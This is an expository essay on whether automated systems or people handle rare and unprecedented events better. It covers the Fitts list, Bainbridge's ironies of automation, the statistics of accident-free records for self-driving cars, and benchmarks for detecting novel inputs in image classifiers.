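# Rare and unprecedented events: how automated systems and people compare

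## The claim and where it comes from

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which parts of a job to automate and which to leave to people. One rule, which goes back at least to the early 1950s, is to give machines the routine work and people the exceptions. The reasoning is that machines repeat correct actions reliably but fail on cases their designers did not expect, while people can handle unusual cases but make mistakes on ordinary ones through boredom, haste or forgetfulness. Each should therefore cover for the other, as when a pilot monitors an autopilot.

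Put as strongly as possible, the argument consists of four claims:

1. On routine cases, machines make fewer errors than people.
2. On exceptional cases, people make fewer errors than machines.
3. The errors of each fall mainly on cases that the other would get right.
4. A person and a machine working together capture both strengths.

Researchers can test these claims separately, and evidence for one does not settle the others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine errs on 1 per cent of cases and a person on 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both err together on only 0.05 per cent of cases. If the person errs wherever the machine does, the figure is 1 per cent and the second opinion adds nothing. Even when the errors are independent, somebody still has to work out which of the two is right each time they disagree, so 0.05 per cent is only the lowest error rate the pair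 could achieve. Under the fourth claim, a person and a machine together do better than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity.

### What counts as an exception

"Exceptional" events can be either rare or unprecedented. A rare event is of a known kind but seldom occurs. Most drivers go years without a flat tyre, for example, but the carmaker expected punctures and put instructions in the handbook. An unprecedented event is unlike anything the designer foresaw, the training data contained or the operator has met. If a driver rounds a bend and finds a fishing boat left across both lanes by a flood, the handbook has no instructions for it. Statisticians can estimate the base rate of punctures, meaning how often they occur among all journeys, but nobody can estimate the base rate of boats on that road before the first one appears.

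Designers can prepare a machine for a rare event. Most airbags are never used, but in a crash an airbag inflates faster than any driver could react. So if "exceptional" only means rare, the second claim is false in some cases. It is more likely to be true of unprecedented events. Whether an event is unprecedented also depends on whose experience counts, since a failure that an instructor knows well can be new to the trainee in the simulator.

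Recognising that a situation is new is different from responding well to it. A smoke alarm detects a fire but does nothing to put it out, while a thermostat can hold a bedroom at 19 degrees through the coldest night on record without registering anything unusual. Deciding whether a case differs from those used to design or train a system is called novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection. Some machines do this and leave the response to a person. *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, a column in Communications of the ACM, describes a program that managed repairs to the computers in a cloud service. When the program reached a state it could not handle, it paused work on that computer and opened a ticket asking a human for help. Calls to the engineer on duty fell from one or two a day to less than one a week.

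It also matters whether a machine's behaviour was programmed or learned. Programmed automation, such as the thermostat, follows rules or equations that its designers wrote, and it goes wrong when they left a case out. A learned system takes its behaviour from examples, as an email filter does when its makers fit it to millions of messages that people have marked as spam or not. It can fail through distribution shift, which means that the cases it now receives differ from those it was trained on, for instance because spammers have changed their style. The classic texts on the division of labour between people and machines deal almost entirely with programmed automation, so their conclusions need fresh testing before anyone applies them to learned systems.

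### From Fitts's list to a slogan

The best known of those texts is a report that ten American psychologists wrote for the board developing the country's air-navigation equipment. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Their answer became known as the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts. It has eleven items, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint and which come to this:

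| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, with great and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
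| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The psychologists argued that people are more flexible than machines. They reasoned that a machine will try only the kinds of solution its designer planned for, while an experienced controller facing an emergency that doesn't exactly match any earlier one can draw on similar ones. They concluded that people have the advantage in "changing situations and unforeseen problems", while machines excel at routine tasks. This is essentially the formula, and possibly its first explicit statement.

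The list had less evidence behind it than its later fame suggests. For performance under extreme load, Fitts and colleagues cited automatic telephone exchanges that had broken down completely in disasters. Informed people believed that human operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues called it highly problematical to generalise from this, and they hedged the whole comparison because nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that by 2011 computers could beat people at face recognition and lip-reading in some circumstances. They still defend the list as a simple description of what engineers do, which is to automate a function when the machine performs it better. Fitts himself had in 1962 called the attempt to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

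Licklider (1960) sharpened the formula in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposing that computers do the work that people can reduce to routine and that people handle "the very-low-probability situations" when these arise. He was describing computers whose programmers had to foresee every alternative; an unforeseen one brought the whole process to a halt. He also argued that unlikely situations matter because their probabilities add up. If an aircraft had a thousand possible faults, each occurring on one flight in ten thousand, about one flight in ten would have a fault. Three years later Jordan, a critic of the Fitts list whom de Winter and Dodou quote, came close to the modern slogan when he wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, whereas machines are consistent but have no flexibility whatever.

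The psychologist James Reason later identified a weakness in this way of dividing work, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou also quote. A machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and the rest fall to the "ill-defined flexibility" of a human being. The person's share is therefore defined only as what machines can't do, and nobody has shown that people are good at it.

### Ordinary errors and unfamiliar problems

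Reason is better known for the classification of human error in his book *Human Error* (1990). A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended, usually because their attention was elsewhere, such as pouring orange juice into coffee. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as leaving the original on the glass of a photocopier. In slips and lapses, the person fails to carry out a sound plan, whereas in a mistake they carry out the plan as intended but the plan is wrong.

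When people say that humans are unreliable at ordinary work, they usually mean slips and lapses. These errors tend to happen on familiar tasks, because people pay little attention to work they have practised. Machines have no attention that can wander, which is a large part of the argument for the first claim.

The other half of the psychology comes from Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Skills, rules, and knowledge*, Rasmussen (1983) wanted models of human performance that would cover unfamiliar conditions as well as routine ones, and he distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth movement without conscious control. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored procedure to a recognised situation. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored procedure fits. As Johnson summarises it in the slide *Rasmussen*, the person thinks up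 a goal, selects a plan, tries it and sees if it works.

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, illustrates the levels with a pilot's tasks. Scanning the instruments and correcting small deviations is skill-based. Responding to an engine light by finding and following the right page of the manual is rule-based. Deciding whether to try for an airport or land on a river when an airliner has no engine power is knowledge-based.

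People err at every level of Rasmussen's scheme, so placing machines at the bottom and people at the top does not capture the whole argument. Johnson lists applying a wrong rule among rule-based errors, and incomplete or incorrect knowledge among knowledge-based ones. In Reason's terms these are mistakes, and unfamiliar events make them more likely. Rasmussen's scheme identifies the kind of thinking a new situation demands, but not how often that thinking succeeds.

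### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the role of the operator who has to wait for exceptions. Her five-page paper dealt mainly with process plants, where operators supervise automatic control from a control room. Designers, she wrote, often regard the operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out. But they can automate only what they can specify, so the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and the standing duties of watching the automatic system and taking control when it fails. Engineers call a transfer of control in either direction a handover.

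The remaining work is hard because, when an operator takes over, something has probably already gone wrong with the process, so normal actions may not work. Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Automation also removes the practice operators need to build and keep their skills. Physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use. A formerly expert operator who takes over may set the process swinging back and forth, then struggle to tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge suffers too, since people retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those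 skills.

The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could maintain effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can alert the operator, but then someone must notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

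Training is limited because instructors cannot simulate unknown faults. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, and she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

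Bainbridge based this claim on cited experiments, observation of plants and plain reasoning. Measurements of how much skill people lose under automation are a separate matter. She judged people impressive at solving new problems when they have time and less effective when they do not. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever investment it required. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

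So her argument applies most strongly to the fourth claim. A Fitts-style comparison is between a machine and a practised, attentive person, but the person on duty when the exception comes may have spent months watching a screen. The better the machine performs on routine cases, the less prepared that person is, and the smaller the advantage that the second claim gives to people. Fitts and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They described monitoring as one of the worst jobs for keeping a person alert, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead. They also urged great caution in assuming that people could take over from a failed machine, a warning that later engineers mostly forgot, although they remembered the list.

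### Sorting tasks by uncertainty

Cummings, an engineer at Duke University, kept Rasmussen's three levels and added expertise as a fourth. She ranked the levels by uncertainty, which grows when information is missing or degraded and many variables are unknown. Skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, if sensors measure the state of the world reliably. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based tasks, a machine can organise and filter data. She considers human reasoning superior at the level of expertise, with the machine as an aid.

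This improves on a split between routine and exceptional tasks, because the same kind of task can be either, depending on the surroundings. Self-driving trucks in mines repeat their routes so exactly that engineers have to program in some variation to keep the wheels from wearing ruts in the road. Obeying a traffic officer's hand signals looks simple but was extremely difficult for the computer vision of 2014. Route-planning software follows clear rules, but it considers only the variables its designers identified and quantified, which may not include an accident on the road.

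Cummings argues that a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many system failures over the same period. This weakens the case for keeping people as a reserve. Combined with Bainbridge's reasoning, it means that reliable automation deprives people of the experience that would justify relying on them.

Cummings nonetheless calls the human and computer together far more powerful than either alone. She gives two examples. In a 2005 chess contest, two novices with three computers beat both a chess computer and grandmasters who each had one computer. In an experiment, a person coached an automated team of search robots and improved results by up to 50 per cent. That figure is a best case, and it compares the coached robots with the robots alone, so it doesn't show how a person alone would have done. Her view of what machines cannot do is also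 dated. She placed knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers "for now" and cited as a recent breakthrough an image-recognition program with 15.8 per cent accuracy. Learned systems have improved a great deal since then, and the limit she described has shifted.

### Three views

Some writers think people are indispensable when something unforeseen happens. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) credits practitioners with stopping most of the developing failures that get past a system's built-in defences. Others think people are overrated here too, and a slide in USENIX's *ACME* describes humans as ill-suited to the complex, unfamiliar tasks that automation leaves them, especially under stress. A third group thinks the answer depends on the design of the joint system, which includes the person, the machine and the arrangements between them. Dekker and Woods, in work that de Winter and Dodou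 discuss, argue that neither people nor computers have fixed strengths and that each new machine changes what the people around it do well and badly. AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) applies this idea to AI, proposing that a system include a model of its own and its operators' expertise so that it can route each problem to the right human when it needs one.

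## Arguments from theory about unfamiliar cases

The claim that people handle exceptional cases better than machines rests on a theoretical argument. A machine can draw only on what its designers wrote or its examples contained, so nothing guarantees a right answer when a case lies outside both. This is true, but it doesn't show that people have any better guarantee, or that a machine that fails on exceptions is therefore less safe overall.

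### Rules and the reasons behind them

A rule specifies an action to take when a condition is met. Suppose a building's lifts go to the ground floor and open their doors whenever the fire alarm sounds, because people can walk out from there. If the fire is in the ground-floor lobby, the condition is met but the reason no longer applies, and the lifts take their passengers to the fire. A designer who thinks of this will add a rule for lobby fires. If nobody does, the lifts will still go to the lobby, because the program contains the rule but not the reason for it. If a case matches no condition, the program stops or uses a default.

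A rule can still work in a situation its author never imagined, as long as the reason behind it holds, which is why the thermostat works on a record cold night. Engineers can go further with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system will behave safely in every case that meets certain assumptions, including cases nobody imagined. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that these proofs typically assume a model of the system with known limits on whatever the model leaves out. For driverless cars, engineers struggle to verify that this assumption holds in every rare dangerous event on the road.

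### A curve read beyond its data

A learned system has a similar problem. Suppose an engineer wants to predict how far a car travels once the driver brakes, but has measurements only for speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second (36 to 72 km/h). The car slows by 5 metres per second every second, so the true distance in metres is the square of the speed divided by 10. The engineer doesn't know this and fits a straight line to the measurements. The best fit is three times the speed minus 21.7.

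| Speed (m/s) | True braking distance (m) | Fitted line (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | −6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 40 | 38.3 |
| 40 | 160 | 98.3 |

Between 10 and 20 metres per second, the line is off by at most 1.7 metres. At 40 metres per second it underestimates the distance by 62 metres, and at 5 it gives a negative distance.

A more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem. Say the engineer has exact measurements at 10, 15 and 20 metres per second. The true curve passes through all three points, but so does any curve made by adding c(v − 10)(v − 15)(v − 20) to it, where v is the speed and c is any number, because the added term is zero at each measured speed. At 40 metres per second, the predicted distance is 310 metres if c is 0.01 and 10 metres if c is −0.01. Yet these two curves are less than a metre apart everywhere between 10 and 20 metres per second, so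 a good fit inside the measured range is very weak evidence about what happens outside it.

To extrapolate, the engineer has to assume something that the measurements do not contain, such as a physical law. A car's energy of motion grows with the square of its speed, and a steady braking force removes the same amount of energy in every metre, so the stopping distance also grows with the square of the speed. One good measurement then fixes the constant and gives the correct distance of 160 metres. But the engineer cannot confirm from measurements at low speed that the force stays steady at high speed, where the brakes may overheat and lose their grip.

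Some neural networks extrapolate much like the engineer's straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained feedforward networks, the simplest kind, on curved functions and tested them outside the training range. The predictions became almost perfectly straight along any direction away from the origin, often close to the edge of the training data. The networks therefore failed to predict quadratic, cosine and square-root functions outside that range. They proved the result only for two-layer networks of unlimited width under idealised training, but their experiments showed the same behaviour in networks of various depths and widths.

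Xu and colleagues also found conditions under which networks extrapolate well. A network continued a straight-line relationship correctly if its training examples covered every direction, and did much worse if they covered only some. A two-layer network made of squaring units could continue a quadratic, although a four-layer one could not. Graph neural networks, which are designed for items connected by links, could find shortest paths through larger graphs than any in their training data when the designers built a suitable step into them. This design assumes that a larger problem consists of the same kinds of steps as a smaller one. The researchers note that choosing the right structure takes knowledge of the task or a long search.

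A causal model is another kind of assumption that permits extrapolation. If every camel in a network's training photographs stands in a desert, the network may misidentify a camel in a meadow. More desert photographs won't help, but knowing that the animal's body makes it a camel, and not the sand, would. Photographs of camels elsewhere would also help by bringing the meadow inside the range of the training data, which is why varied training data matter so much. Weather researchers have instead removed the strongest storms from a model's training data to see how it forecasts them. The results of Xu and colleagues come from small networks with narrow training, and they do not show how much of the world lies outside the training range of a large model trained on a lot of text and images.

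### What people bring to a new case

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) gave people the same kind of problem in *Extrapolation*. They taught participants a linear, exponential or quadratic relationship between the lengths of paired bars, then tested them on bars outside the range they had practised on. *Function estimation*, a later paper about hand-drawn curves, reports that some participants who learned the quadratic continued along the parabola, while others gave an answer close to the one they had learned for the most similar bar. So some people had worked out the relationship, while others seem to have memorised examples, which is what critics accuse machines of doing. People also tend to extrapolate in straight lines, much as the feedforward networks did.

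People bring assumptions to unfamiliar cases. *The Human Kernel* (2015) found that they favour smooth and simple functions. In the experiments of a doctoral dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, people relied on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training relationship very well.

These assumptions can mislead. *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (2021) describes an experiment in which people chose between two continuations of a curve, one of which was compositional (assembled from simple parts). People chose the compositional continuation at least 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but still chose it 68 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy in the second case was therefore 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

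The assumptions may themselves come from experience. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a model tuned to the statistics of realistic function-learning problems. The model reproduced much of how people learn functions, including their predictions beyond the data. This weakens the idea that human extrapolation requires some faculty beyond large and varied experience, though a match in behaviour does not prove that people acquired their expectations in the same way.

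A strong reply in defense of machines is that people too learn from a finite number of cases. Whether an event is unprecedented also depends on whose experience counts, so a company that pools recordings from thousands of cars may have many examples of something that no single driver has encountered. Liu and Feng observe, however, that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, which suggests that they need far less data. But those hours don't include the fifteen years or more that a learner has already spent watching things move, fall and collide, which should also be counted.

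The reply refutes the view that people are guaranteed to judge correctly outside their experience, but it doesn't show that people and machines handle unfamiliar cases equally well. A driver who finds a fishing boat across the road knows from other experience that boats are heavy and that the road beyond may be under water. A system trained only on recordings of driving may lack such knowledge. Liu and Feng suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could supply it, although such models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. We can't tell from theory whose assumptions will fit the next unfamiliar case, so the second claim has to be tested with experiments.

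### Worse on exceptions, safer overall

Even if the second claim is true and machines are worse on exceptional cases, it doesn't follow that people are safer overall. In the invented figures below, the machine does as badly as possible on exceptions.

| | Errors in 1,000,000 routine cases | Errors in 10 exceptional cases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Machine | 10 | 10 | 20 |

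The machine gets every exceptional case wrong but makes about a fifth as many errors in all as the people do. Exceptional errors may be more serious, however. If each does k times the harm of a routine error, the people's total harm is 100 + 5k and the machine's is 10 + 10k, so the machine does less harm as long as k is below 18.

The break-even point of 18 is the number of errors the machine avoids on routine cases (90) divided by the number it adds on exceptional ones (5), so it depends on how common exceptions are. With the same error rates, it drops to 9 if there are 20 exceptional cases and rises to 180 if there is only one. For unprecedented events, the break-even point is unknown because they have no known base rate.

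The calculation also treats errors as separate accidents. Machines that share a design or software can have a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many of them at once. For example, fifty cars that stop on the same evacuation route may do far more than fifty times the harm of one.

Automated cars could avoid many routine driving errors. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that these cars are never drunk, distracted or tired. In the United States, alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent, although a factor in a crash is not always its cause. Kalra and Paddock also thought that automated cars might do worse than people in some conditions, such as bad weather, but such cars could still save lives overall.

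Following the old formula, with the machine handling the million routine cases and people handling the ten exceptions, would produce only 15 errors and less harm than using either alone at any value of k. But this result depends on two conditions: the ten cases must be identified in time, and a person who handles only exceptions must perform as well as one in constant practice. Bainbridge's argument about lost skills is a reason to doubt the second condition.

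### What a clean record shows

Counting failures can't easily replace theory when events are rare, because the count is often zero, and a count of zero is less informative than it seems.

If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So if a system has run n trials without failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can claim only that its rate is probably below 3 per cent.

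If automated cars drive 100 million miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on their death rate is 3 per 100 million miles. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, according to Kalra and Paddock, so the automated cars could still be nearly three times as deadly. Cars as deadly as the average human driver would have about a one in three chance of driving that far without a death. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.09, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

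Researchers could learn a lot about more common harms from the same 100 million miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries over that distance, so a fleet with none would have proved far safer on that measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles without an injury or crash would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers on those measures. Robotaxi fleets have since driven far enough for researchers to compare their rates of the more common crashes with those of human drivers.

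Real fleets do have fatal accidents, and measuring a low death rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 400 years. Safer cars would need even more time to give an equally precise estimate.

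The limit covers any kind of failure, including kinds nobody has thought of, but only while conditions stay the same. A hundred million miles in dry cities would be no evidence of how the cars perform in snow. A software update changes the system under test, and if every car shares a fault, the miles are not independent trials.

Comparing two limits can also mislead. A new procedure with 30 clean cases has a limit of 10 per cent and an old one with 3,000 has a limit of 0.1 per cent, but the gap reflects only the amount of data. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can be incoherent, and that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts use everything they already knew about the risk, as well as the clean record. This is sensible for engine failures,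 which engineers know a good deal about, but harder to apply to unprecedented events because people dispute what to believe about the risk beforehand.

### The curse of rarity

Rarity makes a learned system harder to train as well as to test. Dangerous events are so uncommon that most driving data contain very little information about them, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity.

Networks have trouble learning from rare events because of how they are trained. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how changing the network's parameters would affect the result for each one, and averages these calculations to decide what to change. If only one example in a million contains useful information about avoiding a crash, its contribution is lost in the noise from the rest.

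Liu and Feng compare this average with one that counts only the dangerous examples and sets the others to zero. If ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, both averages estimate the same value. But the average over all examples has a larger variance, a measure of scatter, by a factor of at least one divided by the share of examples that are dangerous. If one example in a million is dangerous, the program would need about a million times as many examples for an equally steady estimate. This factor depends on simplifying assumptions that roughly hold at the start of training, though Liu and Feng expect the general effect without them. As a car improves, it also has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

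One possible remedy is to train on more dangerous cases. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in the preprint of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it receives rewards as well as penalties. Near misses are also scarce. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts dangerous interactions at under 0.03 per cent of driving time. It also cites a test with generated videos of sudden lane changes and similar hazards, on which leading driving models collided up to 26 times as often as on a standard test. Any driving instructor would know these hazards, so the models were failing on events that were rare but not unprecedented.

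Engineers can create cases that are missing from the training data. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, rebuilt ordinary recorded street scenes in three dimensions, put another vehicle in the car's path or on a collision course with it, and calculated a swerve or a stop that would avoid the crash. They then trained two existing driving systems on 100 of these scenes mixed with normal driving. On a separate simulated test, the collision rate of one system, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent. The other, UniAD, improved only modestly. SparseDrive did best after two rounds of training and then got worse, and the reported figure comes from its best version, so it may overstate the benefit.

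Enriched testing uses the same idea to measure safety. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues) builds on a method from *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021). Most of the simulated traffic around the car behaves normally, but at selected moments a vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. This makes crashes common, so the testers give each one less weight. If a move is a thousand times as likely in the test as in normal traffic, each crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

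In one simulated motorway test, the car crashed about 3 times per thousand runs in enriched traffic, compared with about 1.6 times per ten million in normal traffic. After the correction, the two estimates agreed, but the enriched method needed only about 91,000 runs, compared with 190 million for the normal one. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car surrounded by virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached their chosen precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other.

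This overcomes the curse for rare events, but not for unprecedented ones. The correction is valid only for events with some probability in the model of normal traffic, because no weighting can recover an event that the model never produces. Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather for later work. A fishing boat blocking both lanes would appear in such a test only if someone had thought to include it.

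## Tests of whether machines notice that a case is new

A machine that responds badly to unprecedented events could still be safe if it recognised them as new, because it could then stop or call a person. Researchers have tested this ability mostly on image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. A novelty detector gives each picture a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more new pictures also produces more false alarms on familiar ones.

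### How a detector scores novelty

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. For each of its K categories the network calculates a number z, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value counts as a sign that the case is new. Suppose a network has only three categories: cat, dog and horse. For a clear photograph of a cat, it might calculate raw scores of 5, 1 and 0, which give "cat" a probability of 98 per cent. For a fox, it might calculate 2, 1 and 0, which give "cat" only 67 per cent. A detector with a threshold of 80 per cent would then flag the fox image as new.

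Confidence can mislead because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the picture shows, and a modest lead in z is enough to make it high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91 per cent. Still, confidence was usually lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen new case gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect detection gives 100. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle reached 95 per cent when the new pictures showed scenes, but a program trained on the grammar of newspaper articles reached only 61 per cent when the new text came from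 blogs.

Another kind of score uses distance. Before its final step, a network turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far a picture's features lie from those of the nearest category:

M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

Here f(x) is the picture's features, μ_c is the average for category c in the training data, and Σ describes how features vary around those averages. A very negative M means the picture is far from every category. Dividing by the usual variation gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one has 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. In one test that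 allowed false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar pictures, this method caught 90.9 per cent of the new ones, compared with 45.6 per cent for the previous leading method.

Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and check whether their predictions differ. Suppose half the networks give a 100% probability that a picture shows a cat, and the other half give a 100% probability that it shows a dog. The average prediction is 50–50, the same as if every network had predicted 50–50 because the picture is blurred. Statisticians distinguish these situations using entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a 100% prediction. They subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The result is 1 bit for the networks split between cat and dog, and 0 for the blurred picture.

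Conformal prediction can set the threshold for any of these scores. Suppose an engineer reserves 99 familiar pictures that were not used in training, and raises an alarm only if the next picture has a higher novelty score than all of them. If the next picture is also familiar, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100. More generally, if m of n reserved pictures have novelty scores at least as high as the next picture's, the engineer calculates p = (m + 1)/(n + 1). Raising an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent.

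This guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the reserved cases and the next familiar one could equally well have arrived in any order. The assumption fails if, for example, a lens gets dirtier through the winter. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the share of new cases that the detector catches still depends on the score. Engineers also use conformal prediction to give each case a set of possible labels that includes the right one, say, 90 per cent of the time. That rate isn't guaranteed for an unprecedented case, because it is not exchangeable with the old ones.

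### Easy cases and hard ones

To compare detectors, researchers take a network trained on one collection of pictures and test it on a mix of pictures from that collection and others. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a widely used version of this test. Its largest part uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and adds new photographs that belong to none of them. Another part uses a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle, for which handwritten digits were easy to detect as new and photographs of other everyday objects were hard.

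| Score (ImageNet, AUROC in per cent) | Easy sets | Hard sets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| Distance, by the 2018 method | 74.3 | 55.4 |
| ASH, which reshapes the network's features before scoring | 95.7 | 78.2 |

ASH did best on both groups of ImageNet sets, but no method was best on every test. On the hard sets for the ten-category network, ASH scored 75.3 per cent and plain confidence scored 88.0. The distance method, which had been very successful in its original tests, was close to guessing on the hard ImageNet sets. Part of the gap between the columns is by design, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets into easy and hard by how well detectors did on them.

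Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found harder cases inside ImageNet. They re-examined 2,597 photographs that an earlier relabelling project had not placed in any of the 1,000 categories, and identified 655 that clearly showed something outside those categories. One, originally labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The researchers set each detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar photographs. Every combination of network and detector then accepted at least 51 per cent of the unfamiliar ones as well. Among networks trained specifically on ImageNet's categories, the lowest figure was 64.4 per cent. With one leading network, the best detector missed 3.8 times as large a share of unfamiliar photographs as it did on one of the hard sets in OpenOOD.

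The people who checked ImageNet had missed these photographs, so the photographs are harder than a random sample of unfamiliar things. The relabelling was difficult for people too. Earlier annotators had marked 474 of the photographs as belonging to no category, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found an object from one of the categories in 197 of them. Their own annotators had reverse image search and written descriptions from GPT-5.4, and still couldn't agree on a clear answer for 980 of the 2,597.

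### Learning the test instead of novelty

Researchers train some detectors on examples of new pictures before testing them. They usually test such a detector on other pictures from the same collection, which shows that it hasn't just memorised the examples. But it may have learned to recognise that collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, checked for this by training detectors on several collections and testing them on one left out of training.

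On ImageNet, a score that required no fitting had an average AUROC of 89.1 per cent. A detector that Lee and Kang fitted to all the network's features reached 98.9 per cent by the usual check, but only 91.7 per cent on a collection not used in the fitting, so about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On a smaller set of 100 categories, the fitted detector seemed to raise the AUROC from 80.8 to 94.5 per cent, but on such a collection it reached only 74.7 per cent, which was worse than the unfitted score.

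The problem didn't arise when researchers followed the common practice of adjusting a single number on a separate validation collection. Lee and Kang used only two benchmarks and a few kinds of detector. Still, by definition, nobody has fitted the detector on the source of an unprecedented event, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for such events.

### Does the score measure novelty?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Confidence measures how clearly a network prefers one of its known labels, and distance measures how unusual a picture's features are, but neither measures whether the picture is new. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs learns whatever features separate the two, and an aeroplane may happen to have features that the network strongly associates with cats.

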